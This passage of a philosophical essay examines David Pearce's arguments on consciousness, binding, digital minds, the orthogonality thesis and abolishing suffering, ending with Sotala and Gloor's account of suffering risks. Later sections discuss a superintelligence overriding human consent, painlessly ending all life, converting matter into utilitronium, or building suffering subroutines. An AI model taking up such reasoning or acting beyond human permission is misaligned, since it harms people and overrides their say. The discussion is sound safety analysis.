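Scholte and de Haan think there may be no binding problem to solve. They argue that the brain never fully separates colour, shape and movement, because the same cells respond to several features at once. In their study of more than 300 stroke patients, they found no consistent link between losing one visual ability, such as seeing colour, and damage to the brain area that supposedly handles it. They add that artificial neural networks also avoid the binding problem by keeping features together throughout processing.

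Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replies that people sometimes bind features wrongly. In one illusion, red dots drift down and green dots drift up in the middle of a screen, while the dots near the edges do the opposite. People who look at the middle can see *all* the red dots moving the same way. This is good evidence that the brain has to match colours with movements somehow. Arnold also says that the stroke study did link problems with seeing movement to damage in particular areas.

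If binding were only synchrony or shared processing, a computer could probably do it too. But both theories mainly explain functional binding. Pearce can accept that an artificial network correctly identifies a red ball and still ask whether there is one experience of the ball, several or none. Feldman (2016), in *Mysteries of Visual Experience*, goes further and argues that existing neuroscience can't solve the binding problem. Even if that is true, the solution need not involve superpositions.

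### Functionalism and replacing neurons one by one

Functionalists explain all experiences, including pain, by their causes and effects, so they think a computer whose parts affected one another the way a brain's parts do would have the same experiences.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a well-known argument for a similar conclusion. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour doesn't change, so she goes on saying that she sees a red ball. If a brain made of chips has no experience, her experience must either vanish suddenly when the surgeons replace one particular neuron, or fade gradually while she sincerely insists that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds both implausible, and concludes that she would keep her experience.

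Pearce could reply that no real chip would do everything a neuron does. But if Tegmark is right, neurons don't use superpositions to decide when to fire, so it is hard to see why a chip couldn't copy them. Pearce also accepts that an impossibly large classical computer could in principle imitate all of a person's behaviour without feeling anything, so he can't easily deny that the woman could lose her experience and keep describing it.

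That would be strange, but it isn't a contradiction. Functionalism has strange consequences too. Vinding mentions a computer made of lighthouses that exchange signals over hundreds of kilometres. If it ran the right program, a functionalist would have to say that the lighthouses together had a mind. Most people find this hard to believe, but if we didn't know that brains have minds, we might find it equally hard to believe that cells exchanging chemicals could have one.

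If Chalmers is right, a digital computer could be conscious, but it might need to copy the organisation of a brain in great detail. His argument doesn't show that existing AI systems are conscious.

### Boundaries in the brain's electromagnetic field

Gómez-Emilsson agrees with Pearce that binding is a serious problem, but his Qualia Research Institute has explored a different solution. A brain's electrical activity creates an electromagnetic field, which is continuous rather than made of separate cells. But the field extends beyond the skull, which leaves the problem of explaining why one mind ends where it does. In 2023 Gómez-Emilsson and Percy proposed that the shape of the field can close off a region from its surroundings, and that each such region could be a separate subject.

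Jones (2016), in *Neuroelectrical Approaches To Binding Problems*, also thinks electromagnetic fields may help explain both how brain processes are unified and why this produces a unified experience. When Vinding asked why fields wouldn't be enough, Pearce answered that the field from an incoherent light source varies randomly, so electromagnetic fields aren't minds. This example shows only that *some* fields aren't minds, and the field of a waking brain may be quite different.

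Computers have electromagnetic fields too. But the same program can run on many kinds of chip, whose fields may have very different shapes. If boundaries in the field determine where minds are, running a particular program isn't enough to give a computer a mind. This argument supports Pearce's doubts about digital minds without requiring superpositions. It also suggests engineers might be able to build a conscious machine by designing its field, whether or not the machine was digital.

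### What this means for the orthogonality thesis

If Pearce is right about binding, no digital machine could have the understanding that is supposed to make it care. Making it more intelligent wouldn't help, because he thinks the obstacle is how digital computers work.

Pearce thinks a quantum computer might have unified experiences, but he sees no more reason to expect them to include pleasure and pain than the taste of garlic. His best guess is that pleasure and pain depend on special properties of carbon and liquid water. If so, only biological minds, or machines built partly from living neurons, could learn from experience that suffering is bad.

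Anyone who hopes that a digital superintelligence will become kind by learning what suffering feels like therefore needs Pearce to be wrong about binding.

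## Whether an unconscious computer can be superintelligent

Digital computers may be able to do any useful task even if they never have experiences. A pocket calculator, for example, feels nothing but multiplies faster than any person. But Pearce has also argued that machines without experience would be bad at many things people do well. If he is right, a digital paperclip maximizer would be much less frightening, because it couldn't outwit people.

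AI has improved enormously since Pearce first argued this. Its successes count against his argument only if the machines are unconscious, and someone who thinks that holding a good conversation requires consciousness could conclude that ChatGPT is conscious. Pearce can't draw that conclusion, because ChatGPT runs on digital computers, which he thinks can't be conscious.

### The limits Pearce proposed in 2012

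In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce expected digital computers to have trouble with five things:

1. Acting in unfamiliar surroundings. A robot that searches through its possible actions soon has too many to check. Pearce contrasted AlphaDog, a clumsy four-legged robot, with a bumblebee, whose brain is the size of a sesame seed.
2. Predicting people. Small errors about what someone is like now can grow into large errors about what they will do later. People may also change their plans when they hear a prediction.
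3. Using language. We learn what words mean from other people, partly by working out what those people intend, and Pearce thought that computers couldn't understand intentions.
4. Outwitting us. He thought a rogue AI would be vulnerable to "the low cunning of Machiavellian apes".
5. Investigating consciousness. A computer couldn't explore what experiences are like or understand why agony and bliss matter.

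He added that a computer has no self to improve, so it couldn't make itself more and more intelligent. This argument is weak because one program can make another faster or more accurate even if neither has a self.

Pearce accepts that an impossibly large computer could imitate a person, but the limits he describes apply to computers that someone could build. He compared running a human-like simulation of the world to factoring a 1,500-digit number, which an ordinary computer could do in principle but not in a useful amount of time.

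He also hedged, saying that his argument "isn't decisive" and that we underestimate the risk from zombies at our peril. He advised agnosticism about how well robots would ever read minds or model the world, and mentioned that people might "train up" an artificial neural network to manipulate others. This is the kind of technology that would most challenge his argument, since large language models are trained neural networks.

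### Mathematics

Pearce never expected computers to be bad at mathematics. He criticised Penrose and Hameroff for linking quantum minds to mathematical insight, which natural selection had presumably never favoured. He thought mathematical reasoning was a recent and fragile addition to much older abilities, such as perceiving the world.

AI's mathematical results therefore don't contradict his list, but they show how much a machine can achieve without, in his view, experiencing anything. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that within 88 hours the agents proved that the equations sometimes break down under extreme conditions.

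In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written.

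A day later, volunteers certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that it proves the right statement, and several proof checkers to confirm that the reasoning is valid. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that these checks don't explain the proof, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

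Pearce could give some of the credit to Alpöge, who is conscious and guided Claude for months. It would be harder to credit a person for the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt, as Torres reports.

These results also bear on Pearce's claim that intelligence includes knowing what matters. The Poincaré conjecture, his example, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as are the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. People chose these problems, so the machines didn't have to recognise that they were important. But finding a long proof also requires repeatedly deciding which ideas are worth pursuing. The machines evidently do this well, although Pearce thinks nothing matters to them.

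### Open environments

The comparison with the bumblebee holds up better today than the rest of the list. Robots are far more capable than they were in 2012, but a bee still does a remarkable amount with very few resources. It finds flowers in a meadow it has never visited, avoids spiders and gets home again.

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce connects this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are easier for machines than tasks any toddler can do, such as walking across a cluttered room. He thinks conscious animals have the advantage because they can bind what they sense into a single scene. The usual explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while skill at chess has had hardly any time to evolve. This explains the bee's skill just as well and doesn't require the bee to be conscious.

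A machine could also be dangerous without being good at walking, because it could pay people to do physical work or persuade them to do it for free.

### Language and other minds

Pearce was plainly wrong about language. In *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), he says that he would trust the chatbots ChatGPT or Grok over more than 99.99% of humans on most subjects, and that we would call language models the greatest polymaths of all time if they were people.

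Measuring how well these models understand people is harder. They can answer questions like the one about the boy who hides chocolate from a girl, but psychologists have used such stories for decades, and many appear in the models' training text. A better test is whether a model can respond well to someone with a new problem. Pearce's posts link to an article about young people in China who use the chatbot DeepSeek for therapy. One of them said it had moved them to tears. Pearce comments that zombie AI can be kinder than sentient humans, and potentially more diabolical.

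This is only modest evidence, because a horoscope can also move people to tears. But a chatbot that comforts strangers resembles the Clippy that worked as a village psychotherapist in the LessWrong argument. In 2012, Pearce would have expected such a machine to be hopeless at that job.

His general reasons for thinking that people are hard to predict apply equally to conscious and unconscious forecasters. If you tell Fred that he is about to walk to the bus stop, he may call a taxi to prove you wrong, whether you are a person or a computer. Small errors also grow for every forecaster. A machine can outwit us if it predicts people slightly better than we do, even if its predictions are often wrong.

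Outwitting people also depends on persuading them. In the May 2025 interview, Pearce said that zombie AI would soon argue for abolishing suffering more convincingly than he could, despite his thirty years of practice. If it can do that, it can probably argue just as well for causes he would hate.

### How Pearce has changed his mind

Pearce told the interviewer he had been as "blindsided" as everyone else by the transformer, the neural network design behind large language models. He said generative AI amazed him, but he still didn't think unconscious digital computers could support full-spectrum superintelligence.

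By 2026 Pearce was "very cautious" about setting upper bounds on zombie intelligence. He gave the example of chess, where a person who can see the whole board as a single scene will usually beat someone with simultanagnosia, who sees one piece at a time. So binding helps humans play, yet the chess program Stockfish, which Pearce thinks has no experience, beats everyone.

The same reasoning could apply to most of the other limits Pearce describes. Binding may be how animals find their way around and understand each other, but a machine might do these things another way. Pearce now says he is confident only that digital computers will never be subjects of experience and so can never explore the many states of consciousness he thinks are possible. When Elon Musk predicted that AI would soon beat people in every field, Pearce answered that digital zombies are "cognitively crippled by their very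 nature", meaning that they have no access to experience.

He hasn't fully accepted what follows from this. In 2025 he still doubted that "ignoramus AI" could threaten all life. He has written in posts that people who fear such a catastrophe first need to make a convincing case that consciousness is irrelevant or redundant to general intelligence.

### The argument from talk about consciousness

Pearce has an argument that consciousness can't be irrelevant:

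1. People talk about their experiences.
2. If experiences had no effects, they couldn't be what makes people talk about them.
3. So experiences have effects.
4. So a machine without experience lacks an ability that we have.

Pearce's argument is against epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences are by-products of the brain that never cause anything. On this view, when you say "my tooth hurts", events in your brain produce both the pain and the words, but the pain doesn't cause the words. Pearce writes that the truth of epiphenomenalism "would forbid its own articulation". This is slightly overstated, because an epiphenomenalist's brain could still make her defend the theory. But she would have to accept that she would have complained about her toothache even if it hadn't hurt, which most people find very hard to believe. Pearce is probably right that experiences have effects.

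The mistake is in the last step. A horse uses muscles to pull a cart, but a lorry can pull one without muscles. Similarly, pain may be what makes us talk about pain, but something else could make a machine talk about it. So people worried about AI don't have to defend epiphenomenalism, although Pearce thinks they do. They can agree that consciousness does a great deal in humans and still say that machines could get the same results without it.

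Pearce's own remarks about chatbots support this reply. He writes that AI "can already talk more intelligently about consciousness than almost all sentient beings". His argument starts from this ability, and he thinks these machines have it without being conscious.

Pearce fairly points out that language models learned to talk about consciousness from people, who are conscious. If engineers trained a model on text with every mention of feelings and experiences removed, and it never raised the subject by itself, that would be some evidence that consciousness is needed to discover that there is anything to discuss. But real machines learn from what people write, so they can use our discoveries without having to make them independently.

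In the 2020 chapter, Pearce also argues that nobody has any idea how to program a digital counterpart of a person who investigates consciousness. He says that even if a computer could in principle calculate everything a brain does, this would be no more useful than knowing that a description of your brain appears somewhere in the digits of pi. His point about programming was reasonable for programs that people write line by line, but engineers have produced a good conversationalist by training it, even though nobody knows how to write one that way.

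### What an unconscious machine would still not know

The remaining claim is that a machine without feelings can't know what feelings are like. If so, such a machine could study everyone who has ever taken a certain drug, learn to predict from a brain scan who will panic, and still have no idea what the panic is like. It would be like one of the blind people in Pearce's tribe.

Such a gap needn't make the machine less powerful. Natural gas has no smell, so suppliers add a strong-smelling chemical to help people notice leaks. An engineer born without a sense of smell could do this job well. She needs to know which chemical people notice and how much to use, and she can learn both by asking them.

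Pearce himself suggests that with the right theory of consciousness, engineers could build insentient machines that reliably detect sentience and treat sentient beings kindly. If so, a machine can have useful knowledge about consciousness without being conscious. An unkind machine could use the same detector to identify creatures it could threaten with pain.

He has also suggested attaching a module of living neurons to a digital computer. The computer couldn't feel what the module felt, but a sophisticated enough module could explore states of consciousness and presumably report what it found. A machine that needed first-person knowledge could get it this way, or by paying human volunteers.

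The gap would matter more if some unusual state of consciousness let people solve practical problems that no computer could. Pearce hopes that drugs and genetic engineering will reveal radically new kinds of intelligence. They may, but he gives no example of such a problem outside the study of consciousness. He also admits that psychedelics mostly turn people into "babbling idiots" about the states they experience, so for now the drugs probably give people little advantage over a paperclip maximizer.

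### The dilemma

Pearce's objection to the orthogonality thesis therefore faces a dilemma. If unconscious machines can't become very powerful, he can say that every real superintelligence will be conscious and so will care about suffering. But that argument depends on the limits he proposed for such machines in 2012, and he no longer asserts most of them with any confidence.

If unconscious machines can become very powerful, Pearce's own theory allows them to have any goal. Nothing matters to them, so they will pursue whatever goal their programming or training gives them. In the 2025 interview, William Joy asked whether a superintelligent AI might revise its values and become more moral than we are. Pearce replied that AI can already be programmed to do moral philosophy, but that it "can equally be programmed to do immoral philosophy". He also repeated his concession about utilitronium and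 dolorium, this time calling the machine a "zombie ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Here he applies the word "superintelligence" to a machine that doesn't care about anyone.

He could go back to refusing to call such a machine superintelligent, but it would be just as powerful.

Pearce could also avoid this problem by accepting that digital computers might be conscious. A superintelligent computer could then find out what agony is like. But he would have to give up his argument about binding, and he would still have to show that the part of the machine that felt the agony would control its behavior.

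## The expectation that superintelligence would end suffering

Pearce wants to end all involuntary suffering in humans and other animals, an aim he calls the abolitionist project. His original plan relied on genetic engineering and nanotechnology, so the project doesn't strictly need a superintelligence. But he now hopes AI will carry out much of the project, and he expects a full-spectrum superintelligence to share the aim.

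### Replacing pain with degrees of pleasure

Lottery winners and newlyweds are often delighted for a while and then feel much as they did before, a pattern known as the hedonic treadmill. Pearce attributes it to feedback mechanisms in the brain that pull each person's mood back towards a level he calls the hedonic set-point, which depends partly on their genes. He thinks social reform can't overcome these mechanisms, so he would raise the set-point by changing the genes.

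But pain is useful, since a person who felt equally blissful whatever happened would leave their hand on a hot stove. Pearce agrees that uniform bliss would make intelligent behaviour impossible, though he argues that the *difference* between two feelings can guide us, however good or bad both are.

Suppose touching the stove feels like −8 on some scale and letting go feels like 0. If genetic engineers added 10 to both, touching the stove would feel like 2 and letting go like 10. You would still have a reason to let go, because the gap would still be 8, but neither experience would be unpleasant. Pearce calls this "gradients of bliss". He compares it to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasurable throughout.

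Someone used to a pleasure level of 10 might find a level of 2 dreadful. Pearce answers that the lesser of two delights isn't painful, just as the lesser of two evils isn't pleasant. That seems right when comparing a good meal with a better one. It is less clear that a drop in pleasure would make someone pull their hand away from danger quickly enough, and only experiments could settle that.

### Jo Cameron's genes

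In his 2026 posts, Pearce suggests that changing "a dozen or so genes" could make unpleasant experiences trivial. His list includes SCN9A (the pain gene mentioned earlier), SLC6A4 (which affects how the brain recycles serotonin), FAAH and FAAH-OUT.

The last two matter because of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whom Pearce regards as a glimpse of the future. According to Scientific American, she had severe arthritis in her hip but felt no discomfort before, during or after the operation to replace it. She also scored very low on tests for anxiety and depression. Researchers found that she has a mutation in FAAH-OUT that reduces the activity of FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals.

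Copying her condition may be difficult. ScienceBlog reports that researchers studying the mutation's effects in patients' cells found 797 other genes that were more active than usual and 348 that were less active. Two of the altered genes affect mood and opioid levels and may contribute to Cameron's calm, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Smithsonian Magazine notes that drugs that block FAAH had failed to relieve pain, and that Cameron often forgets words mid-sentence. The original study also covered only one person.

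Cameron's case supports Pearce's claim that someone can be unusually happy and still live an ordinary life. But she doesn't have the gradients he wants, because she lacks the warning that pain gives as well as the pain itself. She has sometimes burned herself and pulled her hand away only when she smelled burning flesh. Pearce needs a way to remove the pain and keep the warning, and he mentions "smart neuroprostheses" as one possibility.

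Changing several genes at once creates further problems. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene that improves learning, and the mice also became more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who makes the same change and then adds a low-pain version of SCN9A to compensate, which might in turn require a third change. He expects software to help people keep track, and admits that most of the risks are still unknown.

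### Wild animals

Pearce thinks most suffering happens to nonhuman animals, so he wants to redesign nature too. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he proposes letting herbivores graze in managed habitats and using long-acting contraceptives to limit their numbers. He opposes continuing to breed lions and tigers in their current form, because we would regard a human who behaved like them as a psychopath.

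He has since become enthusiastic about gene drives. An animal normally passes a particular copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. This lets it spread through a wild population even if it makes the animals somewhat less likely to survive.

A gene for feeling less pain might well make a wild animal less likely to survive, since a gazelle that isn't much bothered by a wound may not protect it. Pearce's plan for wild animals therefore also requires people to control predation, hunger and disease. He suggests starting with small artificial ecosystems without predators, but says these pilot studies are "still wholly theoretical".

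### Could, would and should

Pearce's hopes for AI combine three claims: that a superintelligence could end suffering, that it would choose to, and that it should.

The first claim is that superintelligence would be able to end suffering. Pearce asks whether AI could design combinations of genes for lifelong happiness, much as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold doesn't need to feel anything to predict those shapes, and a program that designed these combinations might not either. If Pearce is right about the biology, people could use an unconscious AI to end suffering.

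The second claim changes if people are in charge, because the AI would end suffering only if they asked it to and it did what they meant. Pearce has to assume that the AI has full-spectrum understanding only if it is supposed to choose this goal for itself.

Pearce also expects intelligent life to move towards "superhappiness", because sentient beings spend much of their time trying to be happy and greater intelligence should make them better at it. He acknowledges that this doesn't show they will promote happiness in general, since each could be pursuing only their own. Genghis Khan, he says, "wasn't trying to spread universal bliss". Pearce's answer is that a full-spectrum superintelligence would weigh everyone's experiences impartially. The argument therefore depends on his disputed claim that understanding suffering makes a mind care about it.

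The third claim, that a superintelligence should end suffering, is an ethical one, and someone can accept it without expecting any machine to agree. Pearce points out that many moral views, including Buddhism and virtue ethics, could support his project as long as they aren't committed to preserving involuntary suffering. Such broad support is plausible when adults choose to change their own genes, but less so when the project requires redesigning lions or overruling parents who want to have children in the usual way. Pearce stresses freedom of choice, but expects that "optional" suffering will eventually sound as odd as optional migraines.

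In his 2026 posts, he says people should hand over as much of the work as possible to "abolitionist AI", which won't get discouraged the way he does. On his view this AI would be unconscious, so it would try to end suffering only because someone gave it that goal, which fits the orthogonality thesis well.

### How long it might take

Pearce's predictions of when suffering will end have varied. *The Hedonistic Imperative* says suffering will disappear over "the next thousand years or so". It predicts that the last unpleasant experience on Earth, perhaps a minor pain in an obscure sea creature, will happen well before the year 4000. Pearce thought the year 3000 might be technically feasible but was unlikely. A shorter abstract by Pearce is more optimistic and says "probably well before the end of the third millennium". In 2019, in *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, he gave suffering about a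 50% chance of ending later this millennium.

In the May 2025 interview, Pearce said that suffering had "at least several centuries left to run its course". He remembered his original prediction as "a few centuries", but the prediction in the text was a thousand years.

His reasons for pessimism were mostly political. Genes for suffering will persist unless all prospective parents agree to edit their children's genes, and he thought progress had stalled after the scandal over He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who created gene-edited babies. Factory farming is cheap and still spreading, while meat grown from cells has been slow to reach supermarkets. Even if people stop eating animals, they will still have to agree on what to do about wild animals.

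By 2026, Pearce was asking whether abolitionist AI could end suffering this century. He thinks the technical obstacles are far less daunting than they seemed thirty years ago, and his posts link to a *Nature* report from June 2026 on the first precise genome editing of human embryos. But he fears that the social and political obstacles make the idea utopian.

A more intelligent AI would help with the genetics, but it wouldn't by itself make parents or governments agree. Pearce expects AI to argue for abolishing suffering better than he can, so it might persuade them. A superintelligence might also go ahead without their permission. That would be much faster, but people might have no say in how it was done.

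### Utilitronium

Pearce thinks classical utilitarianism, the hedonistic view that Rawlette's arguments support, seems to require a superintelligence to convert all the matter it can reach into utilitronium. Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce happiness, because they use most of their energy for things like digestion and keeping warm. The same atoms would presumably produce more pleasure if they were arranged to do nothing else. Pearce calls this conversion a "utilitronium shockwave", which would spread through space and replace everything in its path.

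It isn't obvious what utilitronium would be like. A superintelligence might have to choose between a few blissful minds the size of Jupiter and a vast number of tiny pleasures, neither of which leaves an obvious place for people. Pearce doesn't know which option would be better.

Like Häggström, Pearce sees that the true morality might require this. In 2026 he wrote that if value is part of the natural world, classical utilitarianism is the most credible account of value, and that this theory is "inconsistent with long-term human survival".

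Pearce suggests a compromise in which a small archipelago of free human societies survives on Earth while the shockwave spreads through the rest of the universe. He admits that a strict classical utilitarian would find this less than ideal. A machine with purely utilitarian goals would have no reason to spare the archipelago unless the islands had some practical use. People would have to build in the exception, so they would still need to control the machine's goals.

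A less extreme superintelligence would still be impartial between species, so it might side against humans because of how many animals they kill. People slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, roughly ten for every human alive. When the interviewer asked whether human-like minds had a place in the future, Pearce said they did not, and that humans "should be reprogrammed or retired" along with other animals.

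### The benevolent world-destroyer

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, so he faces a different problem. If only preventing suffering matters, it seems we should painlessly destroy all life. Philosophers call this the benevolent world-destroyer argument.

Suppose a superintelligence has three options, with these made-up totals:

| Option | Suffering | Happiness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reform genes over 300 years | 300 | 10,000 |
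| Painlessly end all life | 0 | 0 |
| Painlessly turn everything into utilitronium | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A classical utilitarian would choose utilitronium. A negative utilitarian who gave no weight to happiness would be indifferent between utilitronium and ending all life. Pearce accepts a "lexical" version of negative utilitarianism, in which happiness breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering, so he would also have to rank utilitronium first. None of these theories favours the gradual genetic reform that Pearce campaigns for.

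He replies that advocating omnicide, the killing of everyone, turns potential allies into enemies, and that most people love life too much to accept it. He adds that persuading people not to have children wouldn't work either, because those who wanted children would still have them and pass on their genes. The world also has no "OFF switch", he says, because the methods that might destroy everything are still science fiction.

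These are good reasons for a human being not to try, but they are much weaker for a superintelligence, which might not need allies and might be able to build the switch. Pearce's case for genetic reform depends on it being the only realistic way to end suffering, and a sufficiently powerful machine could have other ways.

Pearce also argues that negative utilitarianism supports a future of extreme happiness, because it opposes even boredom, disappointment and the faintest regret that life isn't better. This explains why he prefers a blissful world to a merely comfortable one, but not why he should prefer it to an empty one, where nobody is bored or disappointed either.

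Pearce's strongest reply is that a negative utilitarian could leave a happy civilization alone once suffering was over, whereas a classical utilitarian would still have to replace it with utilitronium. But a machine that arrives now would face a world full of suffering. Even in a happy civilization, it might consider a return of suffering possible. Pearce proposes genetic safeguards that would make this physically impossible, but the machine would have to be certain that they worked.

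Pearce takes seriously the danger that trying to end suffering could lead to extinction. He wrote in 2012 that idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, and in 2026 he asked how likely an AI given the task of ending suffering would be to end sentient life instead. He says he has no plans for Armageddon. But in 2025 he said that if Yudkowsky is right and AI will soon kill everyone, the last unpleasant experience is imminent, though "sadly" he thinks Yudkowsky is wrong.

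### Risks of astronomical suffering

Some people who prioritize preventing suffering worry more that superintelligence could vastly increase it. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on a scale "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them lived in agony, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

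They agree with Pearce that a superintelligence could be a cure. If it had suitable values and became too powerful for anyone to challenge, it could stop people from torturing prisoners forever or filling games with characters who really suffer. It could also prevent competition between groups from producing a miserable society that nobody wanted.

But they don't assume that it would have suitable values, and they describe three ways in which it might cause suffering:

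- **Suffering subroutines.** This term comes from the writer Brian Tomasik. A superintelligence might build worker robots or programs that feel pain, if pain was the most efficient way to control them.
- **Mind crime.** It might run simulations of people or animals that were detailed enough to suffer, as Clippy did with the factory workers.
- **Flawed realization.** It might have goals that were close to human values but wrong in an important way. Some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams, and a machine that learned values from such people might preserve pain for similar reasons.

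Even a machine that cared about suffering could cause a great deal of it. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonizing space loses the equivalent of 10¹⁴ potential lives. A classical utilitarian superintelligence might therefore use suffering robots to colonize space if designing happier ones took longer.

Sotala and Gloor also consider reasons for hope. One is that people usually cause suffering for convenience, not because they want it, so they might stop when technology gives them an easier option. For example, cheap meat grown from cells could end factory farming even if people became no kinder. Another is that if civilizations filled some of their spare matter with either pleasure or suffering, even a slight preference for pleasure could make the total positive. Even if both arguments are right, there could still be an enormous amount of suffering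 alongside the happiness.

Pearce can reply that subroutines and simulations on digital computers wouldn't suffer, because he thinks digital computers can't have minds. If he is right, some of these risks are much smaller. But he says the abolitionist project "would be transformed" if he is wrong, and he accepts that an unconscious superintelligence could make dolorium.

### Why shared values lead to different plans

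Pearce and these writers are not opponents. Sotala and Gloor wrote their paper at an institute later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the EA Forum lists Pearce as an adviser there. Someone can agree with him that agony is terrible and that we should try to abolish it, and still think that a superintelligence might not care about it.

Someone who cares about animal suffering has a strong reason to work on AI safety before anyone builds a superintelligence. Building one quickly could be the best way to help suffering animals if great intelligence guaranteed compassion, but without that guarantee, it could spread factory farms through the galaxy.

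Sotala and Gloor recommend general work on aligning AI with human values, since most people don't want suffering. They also suggest preparing in case this work fails. For example, designers could give a machine a simple, safe goal to fall back on if its main goal turned out to be faulty.

They warn that "reduce suffering" could be a dangerous fallback goal if there were several superintelligences. A paperclip maximizer could create huge numbers of suffering minds, or threaten to, until a superintelligence trying to reduce suffering gave it what it wanted. Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence would have the same weakness, because it would feel the victims' pain as its own.

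A detailed description of what we value could be dangerous too. If a machine scored each future by its happiness minus its suffering, an error that reversed the sign would make it seek the worst future and produce dolorium instead of utilitronium. Sotala and Gloor cite Yudkowsky's proposal to avoid this by never giving the machine a complete description of human values, so that a reversed goal wouldn't specify which futures we would find worse than death.

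They also think Pearce's gradients of bliss could help reduce suffering. If engineers learned to build minds that worked well without suffering, an AI that needed workers would have less reason to build ones that suffer. But an AI that cared only about paperclips would not use the happier design if it produced fewer paperclips.
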